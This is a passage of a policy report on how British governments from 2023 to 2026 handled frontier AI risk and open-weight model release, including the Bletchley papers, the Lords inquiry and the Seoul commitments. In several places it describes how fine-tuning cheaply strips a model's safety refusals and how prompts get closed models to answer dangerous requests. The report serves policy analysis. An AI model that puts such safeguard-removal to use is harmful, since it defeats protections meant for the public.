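# UK policy on frontier AI risk and open models, from the Bletchley summit to the AI Opportunities Action Plan and after

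## What is an open-weight model, and who makes British AI policy?

Frontier AI is the British government's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials adopted the term in 2023. Since then, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and, from 20 July 2026, Andy Burnham have each had to decide as prime minister how much to ask of the companies that build these models. Much of the argument has been about whether companies keep a model on their own computers or let anyone download it, which they decide themselves.

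Before 2023 the official approach was to leave the models alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a "pro-innovation" strategy in which existing regulators dealt with AI at the point where people used it. A financial regulator could examine a bank's lending software, but nobody was responsible for examining the general-purpose model underneath. The paper describes Britain as less cautious than the EU and more willing to address risks than the US. It also stresses that Britain has little leverage, because it lacks Washington's influence over the industry and the EU's market power. This matters especially for downloadable models, because people in Britain can download a model the same day a company posts it in California or Hangzhou.

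### Weights, and who holds them

An AI model of this kind is, in practice, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers, and they contain whatever the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model as a service, so it can monitor users' requests, refuse customers, or change the model overnight. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. Strictly speaking, open-source AI also requires the code and enough information about the training data for an outsider to study the model and rebuild it. Most of the well-known downloadable models don't meet that standard, and British ministers often say "open-source" when they mean open-weight.

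Suppose a developer releases a model in March, and in April its testers find that the model can help an amateur break into hospital computer systems. If the model is closed, the developer can withdraw it that afternoon and search its records for customers who have already tried. If the model is open-weight, the developer can take down its own download page, and that is about all. Copies on other people's machines go on working. A corrected version is little help, since the people who most want the dangerous ability are the ones who will not install it. Open weights come with "no undo button", in the phrase of CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. (Withdrawing a closed model has limits too. It does not take back what users have already learned, and a thief who copies the weights can make a closed model into an open one.)

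Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals depend on the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can continue the training until the refusals weaken or disappear. CFG says this takes minimal money and effort. It also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. Users also find prompts that get closed models to answer dangerous requests, but the developer can see those prompts and repair the model for everyone at once.

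### What openness is good for

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to an outside company. It pays for hardware and electricity instead of a fee per request, which can be much cheaper under heavy use. A small firm can build a product without paying a larger rival for access, and a free alternative limits what closed developers can charge. The advantage is most obvious for researchers, who can examine the inside of the model and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later. A closed service gives them only what its owner chooses to show.

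Open-weight models also offer independence from foreign suppliers, which is especially appealing in Britain. DeepMind, the most influential British AI company, has belonged to Google since 2014. No foreign company can cut off or reprice a copy of a model that is already on British hardware, and the French developer Mistral promotes its open-weight models with much the same argument. The independence is only partial, because many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and a user who can keep today's copy forever may still need a Chinese company for the next one.

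Data on the economic effect of open-weight models is poor. CFG found few studies, so it cited an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, and the code-hosting site GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice the 2023 figure. Ordinary software is a doubtful proxy for large AI models, and the number of projects does not measure their value.

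The evidence of harm is also thin. CFG conceded in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning seems only partly right, because the lack of such misuse is some evidence that the models already in circulation are safe. It is much weaker evidence about more capable models, and open models have been improving quickly. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, compared leading models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

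If that pattern holds, a hacking ability that worries a closed developer in January will be available in a downloadable model by the summer, whatever that developer does. People worried about open release can argue from this that defenders have little time to prepare, while supporters can argue that a company achieves little by withholding a model when somebody else will soon publish a near equivalent.

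Most open models have nothing to do with this dispute. By mid-2025 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, hosted more than 200,000 models that generate text, and among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times the size of others. CFG proposes treating openness as a matter of degree, with developers allowed to release weights in proportion to the safety they can demonstrate. Somebody would have to check the demonstration before release and have the power to refuse. Britain has a body that can do the checking but has not given it the power to refuse a release.

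### The institutions

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* as its founding paper, and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test leading AI systems before public release, using access that companies grant voluntarily. They also brief officials in Britain and allied countries and fund outside research.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led AI policy from 2023 until 2026. AISI was part of DSIT. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, has now taken over a large share of the responsibility for AI policy.

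Three security bodies can also warn ministers about a model, but they do not license or regulate the companies that make it. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, gathers intelligence from communications and helps to protect the government's own. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that advises on cyber defence. In a statement to the UK Parliament about AISI's work, the government described the NCSC as the national technical authority for cyber security, including AI. MI5, the domestic security service, counters terrorism, espionage and other threats from hostile states.

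Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs who question ministers and publish reports. They can embarrass a government but cannot make law. The Commons has one for each department, but the committees do not change automatically when the departments do, as the Hansard Society's *What happens to Select Committees when Government Departments change?* explains. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was therefore still writing to ministers in September 2026, more than six weeks after its department had ceased to exist.

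### Who is in charge since July 2026

Burnham abolished DSIT on the day he formed his government, as Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported. Six days earlier, DSIT (2026) had published an accounting statement that dated its creation to 7 February 2023, so the department lasted less than three and a half years.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is now part of the Cabinet Office, but its own website still describes it as part of DSIT. The outdated description appears even at the foot of the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute's two directors wrote at the end of November. The government announced the transfer on 22 July in *Machinery of Government changes*, and by November the central government website listed the institute as part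 of the Cabinet Office.

A second, smaller mismatch concerns only the name of AISI's destination. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), published two days after the first announcement, named it as the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This new body houses No 10 and the core functions of the Cabinet Office, so both names refer to the same place at the centre of government, close to the prime minister.

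AI policy as a whole has no single home. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported a letter in which three ministers set out the division:

- The prime minister's office has AISI, the use of AI across the civil service, and an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, which drives overall strategy.
- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has AI growth, investment and infrastructure.
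- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has cyber security policy, which DSIT had itself taken from the Cabinet Office only in June 2025.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works across the first two and attends Cabinet. Nearly two months after the change, the ministers admitted that nobody was yet responsible for a few policy areas. The Institute for Government, a think tank that saw a clear rationale for DSIT, regards most of the redistribution as a return to the pre-2023 arrangements.

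The Cabinet Office is responsible for the risks of frontier models. A decision about open models would be harder to assign to one department, because it could affect growth, dangerous capabilities and cyber defence, which are now the responsibility of different ministers.

### Promises and duties

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no court or regulator can enforce. A company that agrees to let AISI test a model before release, for example, can change its mind, though it may lose goodwill. A statutory duty comes from an Act of Parliament, usually with a regulator to enforce it and a penalty for breach.

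Burnham's statement to senior MPs on 30 November 2026 included both a voluntary request and a promise of legislation. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations within its scope to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours, with fines for those that cut corners. The bill, which creates no duties until Parliament passes it, is aimed at essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and IT providers.

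Officials can set up voluntary arrangements in weeks and revise them as the technology changes, and a company that cooperates by choice may show testers more than one that is doing the legal minimum. These arrangements are weakest when a company has a strong commercial reason to refuse or never made a promise. The chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements.

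The question is more urgent for open-weight models. A duty to report problems after release is useful for a closed model because the developer can act on what it learns. Once an open model's weights are released, a report can help defenders prepare, but the developer cannot recall the model. Checks that could prevent a release have to happen beforehand, and in Britain those checks depend on the developer's consent.

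### Timeline

The safety and growth periods in the dates below overlapped. In the response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer wrote that he had commissioned the plan from the technology investor Matt Clifford "within days of our election", the same month his government promised a law on the most powerful models. Ministers announced AISI's new name a month after the plan, in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

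| Date | Prime minister | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Sunak | The government publishes a white paper that leaves AI to existing regulators |
| November 2023 | Sunak | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and founds the AI Safety Institute |
| July 2024 | Starmer | Labour wins the general election and promises requirements for developers of the most powerful models |
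| January 2025 | Starmer | The government publishes and endorses Clifford's Action Plan |
| February 2025 | Starmer | Ministers rename AISI the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | Starmer | DSIT takes over cyber security policy from the Cabinet Office |
| 20 July 2026 | Burnham | Burnham forms a government and ends DSIT |
| 22–24 July 2026 | Burnham | The government announces AISI's move to the Cabinet Office and a new AI Taskforce |
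| 4 September 2026 | Burnham | The Commons science committee asks whether voluntary commitments are still enough |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham | Burnham calls for humans to keep control of AI and announces an AI Cabinet Committee |
| 9 December 2026 | Burnham | Planned publication of a National Cyber Action Plan |

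## What did British officials say about open release in 2023?

In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, DSIT treated open-source AI mainly as a measurement problem. Officials considered monitoring large language models by the computing power used to train them, but noted that this would tell them less about who had access to a powerful model if development became more open-source. They proposed nothing about the publication of model weights and thought it too early for any specific rules on large language models.

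A few weeks earlier, Meta had shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download.

At the end of August 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *The governance of artificial intelligence*, an interim report based on public hearings and written evidence. It listed open source as the seventh of twelve challenges that any system of AI governance would have to meet. According to the committee's summary, carried by Wired-Gov, requiring companies to make code openly available might help transparency and competition. Letting them keep it private might concentrate market power, but would make it easier to regulate harms dependably.

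The trade-off is fair, but the MPs framed it oddly. Meta was publishing without being forced to, and the practical question was whether a company should be free to publish the weights of a dangerous model. The MPs wrote about code and took no position on weights. They put national security under a separate "existential" challenge and asked the government to explain how it would handle all twelve challenges. The government replied on 16 November, after the summit had ended (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *First Special Report*, 2023).

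### Four papers in three days

Between 25 and 27 October 2023, the week before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government published four papers on frontier AI. The main one was a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*. It had two annexes: *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which looks ahead to 2030, and *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. The last paper to appear, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, lists safety practices that AI companies could adopt.

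| Paper | Who wrote it | Part played by security agencies | Official standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | DSIT, with comments from eight outside reviewers | None credited | Not a policy position |
| Annex A | The Government Office for Science, with help from more than 50 experts | Thanks officials from GCHQ, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency | Not a statement of policy |
| Annex B | No named author | Draws on intelligence assessments | An assessment, without proposals |
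| *Emerging processes* | DSIT, with think tanks and academics | Refers to NCSC guidance; no agency among the named contributors | Not policy that companies must enact |

Sunak presented Annex B as the work of the intelligence community. In Annex B itself, officials described their sources more loosely, as research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and "open source". (In that last phrase they were using intelligence jargon for publicly available information. It has nothing to do with AI models.)

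DSIT covered open release in a few paragraphs of the discussion paper, in a passage about how hard it is to track what people do with a model. Officials wrote that open release makes a model permanently available to copy and adapt, and that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, was a relatively cheap way to improve its abilities or remove its safety features. They warned that people could misuse this, but praised it more strongly, calling it "essential for innovation" and for wider research into AI safety. If anything, they understated the technical problem. AISI later found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo even safeguards built to resist tampering.

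DSIT also saw risks in closed models. It gave the example of Alpaca, an openly released model that was trained on answers from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 and gained some of its abilities without the same safety features. Officials also pointed out that a model offered as a service takes less skill and equipment to use, which could make misuse easier, and that a thief might copy a closed model's weights and run it undetected.

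The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, gave the fullest comparison of open and closed models. Its officials wrote in Annex A that open models posed "a qualitatively different challenge" because making a model widely accessible raises the risk of misuse and greatly increases the number of people a regulator has to deal with. But a larger community can also look for biases and faults, and users can adapt a model to their own needs. With only a few closed models, there might be fewer chances for misuse, but a flaw in any one of them could spread through everything built on it. Officials thought the dangers of this concentration might grow if the models' makers had too much influence over their own regulation.

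### Would open models stay behind?

Officials' forecasts help explain their calm tone. In Annex B, they judged that open-source models would almost certainly improve (a 95–100% probability on the scale they used) but were highly unlikely (10–20%) to be more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025. Most of the experts the Government Office for Science consulted agreed that open models would not catch up, because academics and volunteers could not afford the necessary computing power. But its officials flagged Meta as an awkward case, because it had the money to compete at the frontier and kept publishing larger and better models.

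The forecast held up reasonably well, since open models were still some months behind through most of 2025.

But a lag of months only delays the arrival of a dangerous ability in a downloadable model. A model that trails the best ones may still be capable enough to do damage, which is what matters for security. Officials came close to this point in Annex B, where they wrote that the spread of open-source models had global security implications, especially for models without effective safeguards. They did not say what should happen when an open model became capable enough to worry about.

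The Government Office for Science considered open release in a fictional scenario, the first of five for 2030 in Annex A. Open-source developers, including well-known engineers who left the big laboratories because they disliked the concentration of power there, make the breakthrough by linking several AI systems into agents that can plan and carry out complex tasks. They release the result without much safety infrastructure. Scientists use the new tools to make a series of rapid discoveries, but cyber attacks on infrastructure and public services become much more frequent and severe. By 2030 intelligence services are picking up signs that terrorist groups are trying to develop biological weapons with the tools. The policy problem in the scenario is that authorities struggle to hold open-source developers to account, particularly across borders.

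This scenario is the most alarming official account of open release from 2023, and also the easiest to read too much into. Officials stressed that the scenarios were not predictions. They deliberately left out any new government intervention, so every scenario was bound to go fairly badly. In another of the five, the danger comes from a closed model.

### The harms and their odds

Officials were most confident in their forecasts about crime. In Annex B, they judged it highly likely (80–90%) that criminals would use AI to make fraud, scams and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated, and almost certain that AI would continue to help less skilled people try attacks they could not have attempted before. They thought it unlikely (25–35%) that AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025.

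Officials were more guarded about weapons. They said AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological attacks, but they put no probability on such an attack and judged that the need for physical supplies would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks. In the discussion paper, DSIT reported that experts disagreed about the size of the biological risk. Existing studies had not checked whether a chatbot gave a would-be attacker any more help than a web search. The paper's discussion of openness in this context concerned narrower systems that help scientists design proteins. DSIT noted that developers often publish these as open source, which makes it hard to add safeguards.

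DSIT called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The Government Office for Science wrote in Annex A that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, though many experts thought one highly unlikely. Annex B has no entry for loss of control.

None of these ratings is specifically for harm done with an open model. The only probability officials gave for open-source models was about how good they would become. Justifying a restriction would have required an estimate of how much more harm people would do with published weights than they could already do by tricking a closed service, stealing its weights or copying its answers. None of the four papers contains such an estimate, which would have been very hard to make in 2023.

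### The one piece of advice

Only *Emerging processes*, DSIT's menu of safety practices, advises companies on publishing weights. DSIT wrote it for "a very small number of AI organisations" at the cutting edge and sorted the practices into nine groups. In one group, responsible capability scaling, a company decides in advance which safeguards it will need once a model reaches a given level of risk. In that group, DSIT advised companies to start with small or reversible releases before moving on to large or irreversible ones.

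DSIT gave open-sourcing as its example of an irreversible deployment. It asked companies to consider the risks of open-sourcing and to acknowledge that some models may pose additional risks "even after mitigation attempts", since nobody can recall an open model and users may be able to remove its safeguards. It added that the benefits for researchers, including safety researchers, might sometimes outweigh those risks.

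Under this approach, a company that planned to publish a new model's weights would assess the risks before training and decide which test results would count as too dangerous. Once the model was trained, outside testers would fine-tune it and try a version without safeguards, because members of the public could do both soon after release. The company would then use the model internally, offer it as a service, and watch for problems before deciding whether to release the weights. If the model crossed one of the company's danger thresholds, the company would tell the government and delay the release until the promised safeguards were in place.

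Running a model as a service for a trial period before publishing its weights would have been a real change for Meta, which had released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 without doing so. But Meta would also have set its own thresholds, and it could have ignored all the suggested practices without penalty. The UK government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that Meta was one of six companies that published safety policies on the same day at the government's request, and repeats that the practices were not mandatory.

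Elsewhere in the menu, officials seemed to imply a firmer line, though DSIT never said so directly: low-risk models are fine to publish, but high-risk ones should be offered only as a service. The chapter on preventing misuse deals only with models offered as a service, and officials explained that many of its methods are unavailable to a company that publishes its weights. Such a company can still try to enforce its licence terms, but this is unlikely to deter an anonymous criminal. Officials also wrote that open access to "low-risk models" could improve the understanding of AI safety, and contrasted these with "higher-risk models" that need the methods that are unavailable once weights are published.

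### Sunak's speech and the summit

In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak warned that AI could be used for chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that in the most unlikely and extreme case humans could lose control of it altogether. He announced no restriction on how companies release their models. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* reported that the government would not "rush to regulate". Sunak's main practical announcement was the AI Safety Institute. He argued that it was needed because companies should not be marking their own homework.

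The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had set up inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology earlier in the year. The department's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), published two days before the summit, describes the team's recruitment and partnerships. Ministers gave the new body the job of testing models, not regulating them, which left it in an awkward position on open models. It can test a published model without permission, but by then its findings cannot affect the release. In a later reply to a parliamentary committee, the UK government confirmed that the institute would consider open-source systems as well as those with access controls.

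The Bletchley Declaration does not mention open models. Representatives of 28 countries and the EU agreed the text on 1 November. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable systems, named cyber security and biotechnology as particular concerns, and said frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing. They did not distinguish between companies that sell access to a model and those that give the weights away. The omission was probably deliberate. The signatories included the United States, China and France, where the new company Mistral had just published its first open-weight model, and a short consensus text was poorly suited to settling a debate that had barely begun.

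The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) briefly summarises eight roundtables from the summit's first day. The second, on unpredictable advances in AI, produced the bluntest official statement on open release that year. Participants acknowledged that open access models help transparency and research, but said it is "impossible to withdraw an open access model with dangerous capabilities once released". They said this "merits particular concern" because of the potential for misuse, and called for an open discussion to balance the risks and benefits.

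This wasn't a British position, however, as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired that roundtable, and Britain published all eight summaries as host of the summit, noting that they were not a UK policy document. The two sessions with British chairs produced less on open release. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired the one on what frontier developers should do, and its summary doesn't mention the subject. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, chaired the scientists' session, where participants wanted to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly" and thought that the size of the model mattered. The organisers had also put open-source models on the agenda of a roundtable for national policymakers, but its published summary doesn't mention them.

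On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies backed government testing of new models before and after release. The companies included Meta and Mistral, so the main Western publishers of open weights had accepted the principle. The arrangement was voluntary and did not commit the companies to wait for test results before releasing a model.

### The case for openness

The day before the summit opened, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa. They accepted that malicious people can abuse open models, but said that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection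 from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also feared that governments would rush into the wrong kind of regulation and hand power to a few companies.

LeCun had been harsher a few days earlier, when he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a handful of firms in control of AI. Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who ran Meta's global affairs, had also argued for openness during the summer, saying that outsiders help to find and fix a model's faults. Meta had an obvious interest in openness because it makes its money from advertising and loses little by giving a model away, while OpenAI and Anthropic need people to pay for theirs.

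The acknowledgements give some support to the charge of undue influence. In Annex A, the Government Office for Science thanked seven people from Google DeepMind by name, along with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and nobody from Meta. But it also thanked the head of public policy at Stability AI, which published the weights of its image generators, and DSIT's eight reviewers included Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. Officials had also raised the concern that closed companies might shape their own regulation without prompting from Mozilla. If the closed laboratories were trying to turn the British government against open release, they had little success.

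The two sides were partly arguing past each other. British officials had not claimed that proprietary control was the only path to safety, and their papers already conceded most of what the signatories wanted to say about research, scrutiny and market power. (Other people at the time did favour licences for frontier models, which might have made open release very difficult, so the signatories were not attacking a position that nobody held.)

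Officials and the signatories differed mainly over recalling a model after its release. The claim that scrutiny makes technology safer comes largely from experience with open-source software, where somebody finds a flaw, the maintainers publish a repair, and users install it because the flaw puts them in danger. The claim applies well to biased answers or faulty code but poorly to a model that can help someone plan an attack, since the attacker will not install the repair. The signatories had no specific answer to this problem. Officials had no evidence that any model then available was dangerous enough for it to matter, and the roundtable on misuse had concluded only that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people.

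The closest thing to an official response was the roundtable's call the next day for an open discussion. The UK government was more accommodating in its later reply to the parliamentary committee, writing that it was working to minimise any negative effects of new obligations on "beneficial open-source innovation".

### How strong were the warnings?

British officials were mild about open release in 2023. None opposed it in any of these documents, and most of the documents treat it as one risk among many, alongside a list of benefits. *Emerging processes* goes further and advises caution, but only about the order in which a company takes certain steps. A company that followed all of them could still publish its model's weights at the end.

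In 2023 officials left companies to decide which models were too dangerous to publish. Officials repeatedly and rightly pointed out that released weights cannot be recalled, but that does not settle which models should be withheld. Somebody would have had to name an ability, such as a certain level of help with a biological weapon, and say that no company should publish a model that has it. Executives who read that open-sourcing is irreversible, in a paper from the department that might one day regulate them, could still reasonably have taken it as a sign that restrictions might follow, because British governments often put a new idea into voluntary guidance before they legislate. But a later minister could welcome open models, or try to restrict the most capable ones, without contradicting anything in the Bletchley papers.

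## Did the warnings become rules in 2024?

Ministers had an early chance to turn the Bletchley warnings into rules in February 2024, three months after the summit, when they answered the consultation on the previous year's white paper. In 2023 officials had thought it too early for specific rules on large language models. But in the UK government's response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers said they expected every country to legislate eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured".

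Officials had found a gap in the plan to leave AI to existing regulators. They illustrated it with a hypothetical accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The tool discriminates against a job applicant because the software company built it on a foreign developer's general-purpose model, which was trained on biased employment records. The applicant can bring a claim against the accountancy firm and, in limited circumstances, against the software company. She will struggle to take legal action against the developer, which is best placed to fix the model.

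Ministers therefore made a case for duties on the few companies building "highly capable general-purpose" models, meaning those that can do many kinds of task at least as well as the best models of the day. The duties might apply above a threshold that combined the computing power used in training with results on tests of risky abilities. Half of the respondents thought computing power was a poor guide. Officials accepted that it was imperfect but said some controls might have to start before anyone knew what a model could do. They were exploring permits, licences, transparency duties and rules on corporate governance, but had not chosen among them.

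### Open release becomes a question

Ministers wrote that open release had, overall, been good for innovation, transparency and accountability, and that it could help reduce some of the risks from powerful models but could also make misuse worse. They believed that "all powerful and potentially dangerous systems should be thoroughly risk-assessed before being released", and did not exempt models whose weights would be public.

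Ministers came closest to a restriction when they said that testing before release "could inform the deployment options available for a model". Presumably a company whose model did badly might have to offer it as a service instead of publishing the weights. Ministers did not say who would decide. They left for later the questions of whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release, where to set the thresholds, what the controls might be, and what damage the controls would do. They planned to discuss open release with experts in the summer and to publish an update on developers' duties by the end of the year.

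This went further than the 2023 papers, in which officials had left the choice to companies. But ministers also set demanding conditions for legislating. They would need to conclude that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- they had found targeted measures that would reduce the risk;
- they could not count on all the relevant companies to carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risk;
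- new duties would reduce it significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition.

Ministers had already nearly conceded the point about legal powers, since they thought existing law was unlikely to affect these developers in a way that addressed the risk. The requirement that existing safeguards be inadequate is a bigger problem for open models, because by the time a failure showed the safeguards were inadequate, the weights would already be public and could not be recalled. Tests before release could provide the evidence earlier, but companies decided whether to allow them.

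The condition about harm to innovation would also have been hard to meet. Many open models are hosted overseas, so a British rule might burden British developers without keeping a dangerous model out of the country.

### The Lords ask for compulsory tests

A few days earlier, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had taken a harsher view of voluntary promises in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee heard from 41 expert witnesses and tried to look three years ahead. It called for mandatory safety tests on "high-risk high-impact" models and wrote that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve". Such a law would have applied to Meta whenever one of its models was risky enough to qualify.

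The peers borrowed their definition of a catastrophe from the government's National Risk Register: more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds of damage. They thought AI was not likely to cause one within three years, but they would not rule it out, partly because open models were becoming more widespread. They gave no percentage. They considered three main routes:

- A model helps somebody to make and release a biological or chemical agent.
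- Attackers get much more destructive hacking tools.
- A model connected to critical infrastructure suddenly fails.

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that experts had agreed on warning signs for pandemics but not for such events. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked AISI to publish indicators as an immediate priority. It was much less worried about human extinction, which it considered highly unlikely within a decade.

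The committee also had examples of less severe harm from downloadable models. After the LLaMA leak of 2023, users reportedly turned Meta's model into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded take-down notices. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, had warned that offenders could download legal image software and make such images offline, with "no opportunity for detection". In both cases, developers had no way to stop people from misusing their software, though neither case shows that a model could cause a catastrophe.

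Yet the peers rejected a ban on highly capable open models as disproportionate and probably ineffective. They asked AISI to find ways of tracking models after release, to standardise the documentation that developers provide, and to review how far it was safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. The review could have produced something close to a list of models that nobody should publish, though AISI had no power to enforce one.

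The same committee thought the government was focusing too much on a narrow idea of AI safety and neglecting commercial opportunities. It wanted more computing power, more support for university spinouts, and possibly a British-controlled language model for public services. So people in Westminster who wanted compulsory testing were already complaining under Sunak that safety had crowded out growth.

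### The competition argument

The Competition and Markets Authority, which polices monopolies and mergers, gave the peers an economic reason to protect open models. They quoted its conclusion that a healthy market would need "a range of models pushing at the frontier", both open and closed. The worry is that a few companies will own the large models that everyone else builds on, and gain the kind of power a few firms already hold elsewhere in the digital economy. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which published open models itself, told the committee that past inaction had left the world with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers.

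The authority wanted open models at the frontier, where security officials would be most nervous about them. Weaker open models would help small firms that don't need the best ones, but they would put less pressure on the companies that sell the best. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, came close to admitting the conflict. He told the peers that the government would happily support open models if they never became more capable than they already were, but he was worried about the next generation.

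The committee declined to back either side. It asked ministers to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to avoid rules that would stifle "low-risk" open developers. It also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, where officials end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. To guard against this, peers wanted officials to measure new policies' effects on competition and invite outside criticism before adopting them. They also asked for more openness about conflicts of interest after examining the position of Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired AISI, though they found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy.

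Any limit on publishing powerful models would have been especially vulnerable to this criticism. It would have helped OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with Meta, whether or not it made anyone safer. The government also depended on those three companies for much of its technical advice.

### What the government did with the Lords' advice

Donelan replied in April. UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023), the official record of the inquiry, lists the reply as published on 2 May. In the UK government's *Government Response* (2024), she agreed that large language models would bring changes comparable to those of the internet, and defended the approach in the white paper and the February document.

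That approach already covered several of the committee's points. On catastrophic risk, ministers expected AISI's testing to give early warning of some of the most concerning dangers. They agreed with the committee about assessing powerful models before release but were not ready to make it compulsory. On open release, they had their list of questions and plan for summer talks.

Computer Weekly reported that Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, criticised the response for a lack of action on competition and regulatory capture. She also renewed the call for an explicit competition objective, according to the committee's notice on Wired-Gov. The full House did not debate the committee's findings until 21 November 2024 (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024), after the ministers who had received the advice had left office.

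### What Meta promised at Seoul

Meta and other publishers of open weights made their strictest promise of this period at the next international summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in May. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including the open-weight publishers Meta, Mistral, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20 signatories.

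Suppose Meta wants to publish a newly trained Llama model. Under the commitments, it first assesses the model's risks, including what the model can do and how well its safeguards would withstand foreseeable misuse. Meta has also set thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and explained how it chose them. If the model crosses a threshold, Meta adds safeguards and assesses it again. If no safeguards can bring the risk below the threshold, Meta does not deploy the model.

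The signatories made no separate promise about open release. The natural reading is that publishing weights counts as deployment, which is how DSIT had used the word in 2023. On that reading, the promise is harder for Meta to keep than for OpenAI, because OpenAI can count its monitoring of users as a safeguard and Meta cannot. Since some users will strip out the model's refusals, Meta would have to judge the model largely by what it can do without them to assess it honestly.

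But Meta sets the thresholds and judges its own results, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate". It may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it faces no penalty for breaking its commitments. The promise to protect weights from theft covers only "unreleased" ones, so it doesn't apply to models Meta has published. Companies also promised to keep checking how close their models were to a threshold, but for an open-weight model already in circulation, the results could affect only the next release.

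Britain helped to arrange the deal but had little influence over the thresholds. The signatories agreed to take advice on them, where appropriate, from their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters. None of the original sixteen was headquartered in Britain. Meta, for example, would take advice from the American government, and Mistral from the French.

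The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries also hoped to develop proposals on the most serious risks before the next summit, in France. In Seoul, Donelan spoke about managing risk "outside these models" and making society resilient, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024). She had written in February about preparing for a world in which advanced AI was widely accessible. The February document gave the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could help stop an attacker whether the instructions came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. This approach suits a government that expects powerful models to spread and doubts it can stop them from spreading.

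### What actually bound a developer

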